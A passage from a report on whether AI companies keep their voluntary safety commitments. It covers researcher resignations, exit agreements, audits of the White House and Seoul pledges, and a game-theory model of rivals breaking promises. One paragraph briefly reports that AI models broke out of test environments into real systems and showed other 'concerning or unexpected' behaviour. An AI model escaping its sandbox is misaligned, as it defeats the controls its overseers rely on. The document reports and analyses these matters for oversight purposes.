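| Brundage, senior adviser for AGI readiness at OpenAI | October 2024 | Wanted independence and freedom to publish; thought no company was ready for AGI | No | Deliberate choices by governments and others after public debate |
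| Adler, safety lead for product launches at OpenAI | Late 2024, announced January 2025 | The race to AGI and its pace | Not on leaving; later, a testing rule in the Preparedness Framework | Safety regulation to stop the race |
| Sharma, head of safeguards research at Anthropic | February 2026 | Pressure on staff to set their values aside | No | None |
| Achiam, chief futurist at OpenAI | July 2026 | No complaint | No | More democratic control of OpenAI |
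| Coxon, pretraining researcher at Anthropic | September 2026 | The race to self-improving superintelligence | No | Companies should not decide alone; staff should reconsider their work |

No public record names any of the six as a drafter, though OpenAI and Anthropic have not said who wrote all of their texts. Brundage came close, having started OpenAI's external testing programme and led the work on its first system cards, but he joined a few months after the company published its Charter. Achiam was already at OpenAI when the Charter was published and may have commented on the draft. Sharma helped write one of the first safety cases, a structured argument that a model's safeguards are good enough. Coxon trained models and had no part in carrying out or overseeing a commitment, so he was not an insider in the sense used for the other cases.

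Adler and Coxon objected mainly to the race to develop AI. Fortune (2025) quotes Adler as calling it "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". He argued that no company knows how to align AI and that haste makes it less likely that anyone will find out in time. Brundage left OpenAI because he thought he could achieve more outside, where he could publish without the company's constraints. Kokotajlo left because he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders.

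Sharma's letter is the hardest to interpret. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* quotes him as writing that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but calls the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". He resigned on 9 February 2026, 15 days before Anthropic published the policy that dropped its promise to pause. He may well have known the change was coming, but it may not be why he left. He wrote of "interconnected crises" that went far beyond AI, and according to Tech Brew (2026) he planned to study poetry. NDTV's headline, *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*, also inflated his position, since the article below it said he led one research team.

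Achiam left OpenAI after nine years without protest. In his farewell message, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *AI #179 Part 2*, he told colleagues that risk cannot be separated from progress and that they should pursue both progress and safety. He also wrote that OpenAI would hold power "like the power of a state" and should become "progressively more democratic", which implies that he thought its current governance was inadequate. He admitted that no plan existed for making it more democratic.

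At least two of the six became more specific after they left. In June 2024 Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India, using OpenAI's unreleased GPT-4, before the two companies' joint safety board approved it. Microsoft first disputed this and then confirmed it. The claim concerned an internal procedure, not a published promise, but it could be checked and was correct. In April 2025 Adler pointed out that OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular purpose, and that OpenAI had left this out of its list of changes. This was a former insider rejecting a published text, but it attracted much less notice than his remarks about the race.

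### Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation on X on Tuesday 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years in the industry. Gizmodo reports that he joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on GPT-4o, and moved to Anthropic in 2026. He had been at Anthropic for four months when he announced his resignation.

The researcher who resigned from Anthropic wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", but he criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. In passages quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, he wrote that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic staff understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would be as careful. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety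 discussion* (2026) reports that his main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself more capable without human help.

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, distinguishes Coxon's argument from the cruder claim that the companies' safety work is fake. Coxon thought this work was inadequate for the pressure the researchers work under, and that private companies should not decide by themselves whether to build such systems.

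The day after his announcement, he gave Axios an interview that is more useful for judging commitments than the posts. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but was worried about what it would do later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also described an atmosphere of "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which made it easier for people to justify continuing.

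Coxon's testimony is therefore good evidence of how people at two companies talked about the race, and few others have worked at both. It is poor evidence about compliance, because a pretraining researcher who spent four months at a company is unlikely to know whether it followed its safety policy. When Axios asked, Coxon did not say that the company had violated the policy.

Other events supported Jacob Coxon's description of the hazards. Besides OpenAI's Hugging Face breach, Anthropic had admitted that summer that its models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models on 17 September, the day PBS News carried its interview with Coxon, *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). These incidents show that the companies' controls had failed, but whether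 the companies had been irresponsible depends on what they knew beforehand.

Coxon said he was leaving the industry. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that he also urged others to rethink their work. On 5 October he appeared at a New York City Council hearing on a package of AI bills. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, had asked AI whistleblowers to come forward. The term fits Coxon only loosely, because he had disclosed no secret and accused nobody of breaking a rule.

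### The colleagues who agreed with him

Earlier departures had usually met with silence or a polite farewell from the company. This time, three safety researchers still at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that developers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that the more senior employees are more worried. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

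Their support carries weight because they had reason to keep quiet. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and few employees in that position would volunteer that their company has no plan for its central problem. But Hubinger also wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's statement that neither company is acting responsibly. He and Marks confirmed that people inside think the technology may be lethal and build it anyway, but neither said that Anthropic had broken a commitment.

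Anthropic has warned about catastrophic risk since its founders left OpenAI, so an employee who repeats the warning in stronger words embarrasses the company but still broadly agrees with its public position. The openness of September 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that staff would feel free to report a specific failure, such as a particular test that Anthropic had failed to carry out, and give the date.

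Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that Coxon was sincere and that a substantial group at the leading companies shares his views, though perhaps not a majority. He gives their agreement less weight because he thinks living among colleagues who all expect superintelligence distorts their forecasts. He says people at these companies, and at Anthropic especially, work with "a religious energy". He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing and worries more about attacks on infrastructure. His point about shared surroundings is fair, since people who work in the same building and read the same arguments do not estimate the size of a risk independently. They are more reliable on matters they can observe directly, such as whether their own team has a plan.

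In July, a larger group had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories were more than 1,100 employees of the leading companies, or more than 1,300 by Nolan's count, and included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. Altman called the letter "very important" and apparently said OpenAI had helped work out its wording, according to a reporter's notes that Mowshowitz quotes. The letter was hardly dissent, since a chief executive could praise it, but it does show that employees who had not resigned were also worried about the pace.

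### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI risked a great deal of money if they criticised it. That month the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing staff to promise in writing never to disparage it or reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and said the amount at risk was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

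Altman apologised on 18 May. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, bearing his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise in return, and would not cancel vested equity. Anthropic had used similar terms in some severance agreements. In July it said it would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise a safety concern.

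OpenAI may be right that it never carried out the threat, but nobody deciding in 2023 whether to speak could have counted on that. The silence of people who left before May 2024 is therefore almost no evidence that they were content. Kokotajlo is the only one of the six who left while the old terms applied. Leike complained about computing power on 17 May, before the company had released anybody from those terms, when speaking could still have cost him money.

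On 4 June 2024, 13 people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were then still at OpenAI. They asked AI companies for four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no financial retaliation for it
- an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation
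- a culture of open criticism, as long as employees protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against staff who go public after other channels have failed

The signatories argued that existing whistleblower law mostly covers illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They also wrote that they did not trust companies' special governance structures to provide enough oversight. Yet they asked the companies to adopt their four principles voluntarily. If a company had agreed, its employees would have depended on one voluntary promise to complain that the company had broken another.

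### Money and publicity

A former employee who owns shares loses money if a warning is believed, so criticism from a shareholder is somewhat more credible than praise. Coxon, unusually, had nothing to gain from Anthropic's valuation, because employees must stay six months before their equity vests and he left after four. He still owned equity in OpenAI, so his criticism of OpenAI went against his financial interest. Axios contrasts him with researchers who had resigned after years, presumably with their shares secured. That comparison is a little unfair to those researchers, since they also knew more after staying for years.

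Giving up money shows that a person is sincere, but not that he is right about extinction or about a company he knew for four months.

Coxon had also planned his announcement. He gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted, and Lambert suspects that he asked AI safety groups to spread the posts. Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert calls this opportunistic and normal, and does not think anyone foresaw the result. Huamani (2026) writes in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Leike's had drawn 6.1 million views in 2024, and Sharma's about 1 million in its first two days.

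Lichtenberg warns against treating that difference as a measure of truth. He cites the "availability cascade", described by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. He also points out that public opinion had turned against data centres by September 2026, so Coxon had a readier audience than Leike. The broadest claim got the most attention. Leike's claim about a shortage of computing power could be checked against OpenAI's records, but it reached about a sixteenth as many people.

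### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

Three weeks after Coxon left Anthropic, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 8 October they published a letter they had sent to the company's safety oversight groups. OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026).

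Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports the researchers' accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him because of how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

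OpenAI did not say what information the researchers had mishandled or who received it. It may have had good reasons, since a full account could repeat the disclosure or expose the company to a legal claim from the people it dismissed. AI companies have to protect their secrets, and safety researchers can break confidentiality rules too. Both accounts could be true if the three broke a rule to do something they considered necessary for safety. Outsiders can't tell whether one account is true, or both, without seeing the material.

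This case bears more directly on commitments than Coxon's does. The letter urged OpenAI to keep its promises to let independent safety monitors into the company and to preserve the ability to monitor its most advanced models. Balesni was an insider whose job was to carry out one of these commitments. He and his colleagues defended the promises and worried that they were at risk, but did not say that OpenAI had already broken either one.

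They also feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged others from speaking. Their colleague Robinson was willing to criticise the company in an essay published within days, but he was resigning anyway. Silence would matter most among staff who still deal with evaluators every week. An evaluator inside a company learns a good deal from conversation, and staff who don't know which conversation got Korbak dismissed have a reason to say less.

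### What people inside companies told researchers

Resignation statements come from a few people who chose to speak, while interview studies reach people who have kept their jobs and can talk anonymously. Four of the best-known interview studies appeared between 2019 and 2023. They are now dated, because they mostly describe work on fairness, privacy and similar questions before safety frameworks existed.

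Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed people responsible for ethics at Silicon Valley companies, whom they called "ethics owners". *Owning Ethics* (2019) describes how ethics owners had to fit their work to three industry beliefs: that talented engineers know best, that technology can fix most problems, and that the market decides what is possible. They could propose a new checklist or tool much more easily than they could propose not selling something.

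Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). Most said their company acted in response to pressure from the press, customers or regulators. Much of the responsible AI work depended on individuals doing it on top of their normal duties, and companies seldom counted it when judging their performance.

Sanna Ali and colleagues reached similar conclusions in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), drawing on the experience of 25 practitioners. Product launches took priority, ethical improvements were hard to express in the numbers managers used, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the practitioners relied on. Anyone who raised a problem took a personal risk, and people from marginalised backgrounds felt this most.

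David Widder and colleagues looked beyond ethics teams in *It's about power* (2023), surveying 115 software engineers and interviewing 21, across five continents. The engineers had little trouble recognising ethical problems, which ranged from simple bugs to doubts about whether their industry should exist. But they lacked the power to do anything about them, and those with insecure jobs or visas had the least power.

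These findings support one part of what departing staff say. People who stayed in their jobs also complained that commercial deadlines took priority over their work and that they could not change much, so the complaint does not come only from people who had fallen out with an employer. The samples are small, though, and frustrated people were probably more likely to volunteer. None of the studies compared what a company did with what it had promised in writing.

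For a newer study, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, from universities and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Coxon resigned over the same risk a year later. Almost all the researchers favoured more transparency, but they disagreed about whether regulators should set red lines, which suggests that people who fear the race don't all want the same remedy.

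### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes in general terms the choice these employees face. Members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave ("exit") or stay and complain ("voice"). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. Voice also works better if the organisation believes its critics might leave. But if those who care most about quality leave first, the organisation loses the people who would have complained most effectively.

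In Hirschman's theory, someone who leaves an organisation that produces what he calls a public evil, such as an unjust war, still has to live with the results, unlike a customer who stops buying a bad product. The theory fits AI companies well, since leaving one did not make Coxon any safer from superintelligence. Hirschman saw that this can keep people in their posts long after they have lost faith, because they hope to prevent something worse, and staying seems more important as things get worse. Hubinger's position fits this description, since he thinks the danger is extreme and that his employer has no plan, but still works there.

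Hirschman was suspicious of such reasoning. He discussed officials under President Johnson who doubted the Vietnam War but didn't resign. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official doubters, listened politely, and discounted views they could predict. An AI company could do the same with well-known pessimists on its staff, and even cite them as proof of its openness. Resigning avoids this, and the six people who left in practice exchanged arguing internally for speaking publicly. Brundage, who left in order to publish, said as much.

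Brundage was writing about the weakness of corporate promises long before he left OpenAI. In 2020, while still there, he was the lead author of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which argued that AI principles were not enough and that developers should make claims outsiders could verify. Critics who leave can say this more freely, but like Axon's former advisers, they lose access to inside information and are less able to verify any particular claim.

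### Why satisfied drafters are missing from the record

Some people who leave defend their former employer. When John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on alignment, he wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area". Less than three months earlier, Leike had said nearly the opposite. Schulman had reason to leave on good terms, but he had no obvious need to mention the company's support for alignment work.

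Drafters rarely defend a company's commitments in public, as Karnofsky did for Anthropic's policy, and there is little reason to expect more of them to do so. A drafter who thinks a company is keeping its promises has no news to offer, and the company already makes that case in its own announcements. Karnofsky wrote at length because the policy's critics were angry, and he would probably have published much less if nobody had objected.

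An example with invented numbers shows how far this can distort the record. Suppose 1,000 people have worked under a commitment, and 800 are satisfied with how the company kept it while 200 are not. Of the satisfied group, 2 per cent speak publicly. Of the dissatisfied group, 30 per cent do so if they are free to, but only 4 per cent if criticism could cost them their equity.

| | Satisfied (800) | Dissatisfied (200) | Critical share of public statements |
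|---|---|---|---|
| Free to speak | 16 speak | 60 speak | 79% |
| Criticism may cost equity | 16 speak | 8 speak | 33% |

A fifth of the workforce is dissatisfied in both cases, but the record looks damning in the first and fairly reassuring in the second. Counting resignation statements therefore can't show how common dissatisfaction is. It can't show a trend either, because OpenAI changed its exit agreements in May 2024, and that change alone would probably have increased criticism.

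The problem is less severe where the full list of people involved is public. The European expert group had 52 members. Metzinger, Pachl, Coeckelbergh and Hidvegi publicly criticised its documents or the Commission, and even if a few others did too, most members did not. OpenAI's compute pledge had two named authors, and one of them complained. At Axon, nine of the 12 board members resigned together. OpenAI's Charter and the first version of its Preparedness Framework have no named authors, so nobody can calculate what proportion of them later complained.

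## Audits of whether AI companies kept their promises

Several groups of outside researchers have checked whether companies kept their promises. They list what each company promised and look for evidence that it did those things, without relying on people who resign.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Each made the same eight promises:

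- to attack its own models in search of dangers ("red-teaming")
- to share information about risks with governments and other companies
- to protect model weights from theft
- to reward outsiders who report flaws
- to mark AI-generated audio and images
- to publish reports on what its models can and cannot do
- to research risks to society
- to use AI on society's greatest challenges

The companies said they intended to keep these promises until laws on the same subjects took effect. The White House created no procedure for checking whether they did.

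Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight promises into 30 items, each taken word for word from the text. They gave a company 1 on an item if it had published enough evidence that it had done what the item required, and 0 otherwise, for a total of 480 scores. They used only what companies had disclosed by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed on about 76 per cent of the scores, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from ambiguous wording in the promises.

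The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first, satisfying 25 of the 30 items (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which counted forum membership as evidence on two items about sharing information.

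Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92 per cent. Many got full marks automatically because their main models produced no audio or images, but the eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in their summary and 23 per cent in their results. The higher figure gives Palantir the three security points by default, because they thought it did not develop frontier models of its own. Those points also raise Palantir's total score from 37 to 47 per cent. Companies have a good reason to say little about their security, so a low score is harder to interpret here than on any other topic.

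### One promise, two possible scores

The companies' promises included working on "protecting children". Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point because it worked with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organisations that fight child sexual exploitation. They also noted that Meta encrypts messages on its platforms so that only the sender and recipient can read them, which prevents anyone from detecting such exploitation there.

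Meta kept the promise if it requires a company to do something useful for children, but a scorer could mark it as broken on the same facts if it requires the company's conduct as a whole to make children safer. Meta could reply that the commitments are about AI and that encrypting messages is a separate matter. The White House text doesn't settle which reading is right. Scoring the promise 0 instead of 1 would lower Meta's score for research on societal risks from 75 to 50 per cent, and its overall score from 67 to 63 per cent.

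The researchers chose the lenient reading for every company and credited any constructive step, even if the company's other actions worked against it. On that basis, 11 of the 16 companies got the point for protecting children. The researchers came to doubt whether commitments this general mean anything.

Vague wording lets a company present almost anything it already does as compliance, and it prevents critics from proving a breach. Meta, for instance, said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, which anyone could read. Salesforce cited a programme that rewards people for reporting software flaws, but did not say that it covered the company's AI systems. The researchers accepted neither claim, although Meta earned points for sharing information in other ways.

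### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

Sixteen companies initially joined the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and more had joined by February 2025. The first group included the leading American developers as well as Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, and Samsung and Naver from South Korea. They promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

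AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the text. The companies had to define thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, a stricter promise than any in the White House list. Their promises to assess risks during training and to consider the results of outside evaluations were weaker, because both applied only "as appropriate".

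*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) reports that the Seoul text drew on safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. The deadline therefore required little of these three. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the 16 original signatories had not publicly fulfilled the whole commitment. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists six companies that complied fully, four that complied in part and six that fell short. Anthropic received the best grade, a B-. The Midas Project found every company's risk thresholds vague, including those of companies that had published a framework on time.

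By the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 companies with a published framework. Six signatories still had none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

The deadline probably still did some good. Several companies wrote their first safety framework, and anyone could check whether a company had published one on time. More than half of the frameworks appeared in 2025, according to a November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

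The frameworks themselves were weak. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. The researchers deliberately set a demanding standard, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Most of the researchers worked for SaferAI, and they disclosed that it had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

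In this assessment, vague wording lowered a company's score, so "we may consider" a measure earned fewer points than "we will". Most companies used vague wording for important steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision.

Stelling and colleagues also describe how xAI dropped the specific thresholds in its draft framework. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds in tests of cyberattack skills, and in August it published a final framework without them. The thresholds had only been in a draft, so xAI broke no rule it had adopted. But it had promised in its framework to share test results, and it released Grok 4 without a model card.

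### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published nothing about its safety that day. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, describes what followed. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini explained that the release was "experimental". The company published a safety report on 16 April. On 28 April it added that outside testers had taken part, but did not name them.

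Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought Google had broken its promises to the White House and the Seoul summit. A later Fortune article quoted Google calling any such suggestion "inaccurate" and an expert calling the six-page report "meager". A longer report appeared in late June. In an open letter released by PauseAI in August and first reported by Time, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating its pledges.

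Google had promised to report on its models' capabilities, but the commitment set no deadline, so publishing a report three weeks after release did not clearly breach it. Google had also promised to assess risks before deployment. A spokesperson said the company had done so, but outsiders could not check. Google told Time that it gave the model to the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests such systems, only after release. Government testing loses much of its purpose that late, but the companies had agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

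PauseAI's strongest argument concerns the eighth commitment, in which companies promised to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders help to assess their models. A company may answer that no outsider took part, but it has to answer. In April Google did not answer when Fortune asked about the institute's role, which PauseAI calls an explicit violation. Google could point out that the text sets no deadline and does not require an explanation for every model, but this is a weak defence because governments had little use for the information once the public was using the model.

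Like Google, Meta and OpenAI disclosed less than people expected. Fortune noted that Meta's report on Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". The Seoul text partly supports OpenAI's argument, because it defines frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company can therefore exempt any model weaker than its own best.

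### The 2026 AI Safety Index

The latest broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The index covers safety practice in general, so it only partly tests whether companies kept their promises. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to a danger threshold. The reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The evidence ends before OpenAI partly paused work on Astra in August and Anthropic delayed its next model in November, so the index cannot show whether weaker pledges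 made companies less cautious.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers can add their own safeguards. The reviewers also chose their own weightings, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't recalculate the index's grades, although they can recalculate the White House scores.

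### Secrecy and disclosure

All these assessments depend heavily on what companies publish. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks but has not released the results, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. An outsider has to score such a company much like one that ran no tests. In the 2026 index, the four companies that did not answer the institute's survey received the four lowest grades. They may have poor safety practices, or they may just disclose little. Not answering also lowers a company's score directly, because answering the survey is one of the indicators.

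The opposite error is also possible, because a company can raise its score by publishing more without making its models safer. All 16 White House signatories got the point for reporting their models' capabilities, which they have commercial reasons to advertise. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research because of its Preparedness Framework, which is a policy document, although it had closed its Superalignment research team earlier the same year. Stelling and colleagues likewise warn that they checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works.

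The scores also can't show whether a promise changed a company's behavior. A company that was already red-teaming its models in 2022 gets the same point as one that started because it had signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories report after six months on what they have done differently.

Reviewers with access to internal records could solve some of these problems. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for such reviews and notes that Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in 2026, unpublished examples lowered its opinion of the company's monitoring, which suggests that access can change a reviewer's judgment.

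### Comparison with the insiders' accounts

| Company | White House promises (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Safety practice in 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
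| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | F |
| Apple | 13% | Did not sign the Seoul text | Not graded |

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies with the best-known departures, hold the top two places in all three assessments. One reason is that only companies that employ safety staff can have them resign in protest. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, for example.

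Insiders and auditors also use different standards. Leike compared the computing power his team received with what it needed, whereas an index mostly compares a company with its rivals. OpenAI can rank first among 16 companies and still have given one team too little computing power. The White House study could not have detected that shortage, because the compute pledge was not among the eight promises and the researchers excluded press reports. The nearest item was the promise to empower "trust and safety teams", on which OpenAI scored 0 only because the researchers found no mention of a team by that name.

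The audits give more support to complaints about design. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the 12 frameworks did not provide for internal audits. Both points fit Toner and McCauley's objection that a company cannot be trusted to supervise itself.

The audits are harder to compare with the views of people who drafted the White House and Seoul texts. The Seoul text names the companies that agreed to it but not the individuals who wrote it. When Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary promises were enough (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*), the British government, which announced the agreement jointly with South Korea, called it "a historic first". No company had yet had time to keep it. The magazine also cited a report that three of the four developers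 that had agreed in 2023 to let the British institute test models before release had not yet done so. Several people told Transformer that the 2023 White House commitments were a good first step, because they were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers try out ideas (*AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*).

The White House scores do not show that companies kept precise promises better than vague ones, though Metzinger and other insiders blamed vague wording for the weakness of such texts. Only two companies showed that they had red-teamed their models for every risk on the White House's list, and only Anthropic published evidence of a programme to detect insider threats, while 11 got the point for protecting children. Precise promises were harder to satisfy, and failures to keep them were easier to see.

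Whether companies keep a promise also seems to depend on how much they could lose by keeping it. Many kept the precise promise to publish a framework, though sometimes late, and had little to lose by doing so. The promise to stop at a threshold was also fairly precise, but a company that kept it could have lost its position in the market, and four leading developers weakened the promise. Its precise wording let outsiders see the change but did not prevent it.

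## Economic models, other industries' codes and promises backed by law

The AI developers that weakened their promises to stop at a danger threshold may never have meant to keep them, or they may have been sincere and later found good reasons to break them. Economists have simple models of how a company comes to break a sincere promise. Researchers can check these models against decades of data on what companies in older industries did after they signed a voluntary code.

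### Two rivals and a safety promise

In this example, two AI companies have each promised not to release a model until its safeguards are ready. In the table, the first number in each pair is what company A gets and the second is what company B gets. The numbers are invented and stand for everything a company values, including profit and safety.

| | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
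| A keeps its promise | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| A breaks its promise | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

If B keeps its promise, A gets 8 by keeping its own and 10 by breaking it. If B breaks its promise, A gets 2 by keeping its own and 4 by breaking it. A therefore does better by breaking its promise whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both break their promises and get 4 each, although they would have got 8 each if both had kept them.

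A penalty larger than 2 reverses this. With a fine of 3, if B keeps its promise, A gets 7 by breaking its own and 8 by keeping it. If B breaks its promise, A gets 1 by breaking its own and 2 by keeping it. If the authorities catch only one breach in three, the fine must exceed 6, because A will multiply it by the chance of having to pay.

The companies can also do without a fine if each makes its commitment conditional on the other's. Suppose B keeps its promise until it catches A breaking its own, and then stops holding back. Let *d* be the probability that B catches a breach. By breaking its promise, A gets 4 if B catches it and 10 if not, which averages 10 − 6*d*. Keeping the promise gives A 8, which is better when 10 − 6*d* < 8, so *d* must be above one third. If B's commitment is unilateral, A has no such reason to keep its promise, because B would hold back whatever A did.

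False alarms make it harder to keep A honest. If B wrongly accuses an honest A a quarter of the time, and both then stop holding back, A gets only 7 on average by being honest. B must therefore catch more than half of real breaches to deter A from cheating.

### Which assumptions are doubtful for AI

The result depends on numbers whose real values nobody knows. If being first to build a very powerful system is worth 20 instead of 10, the fine must exceed 12, or the chance of detection must exceed three quarters. Detection is also difficult, because a company can see when a rival releases a model but not whether the rival has skipped a test or ignored a warning during training.

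The game also assumes that both companies prefer mutual restraint to a race, which Karnofsky doubted was true of some of Anthropic's rivals. Suppose company B values mutual restraint at only 3 and a race at 4. Even if A is certain to catch every breach, A's threat to stop holding back has no effect on B, because B would rather race. Only an outside penalty greater than 7 could restrain B.

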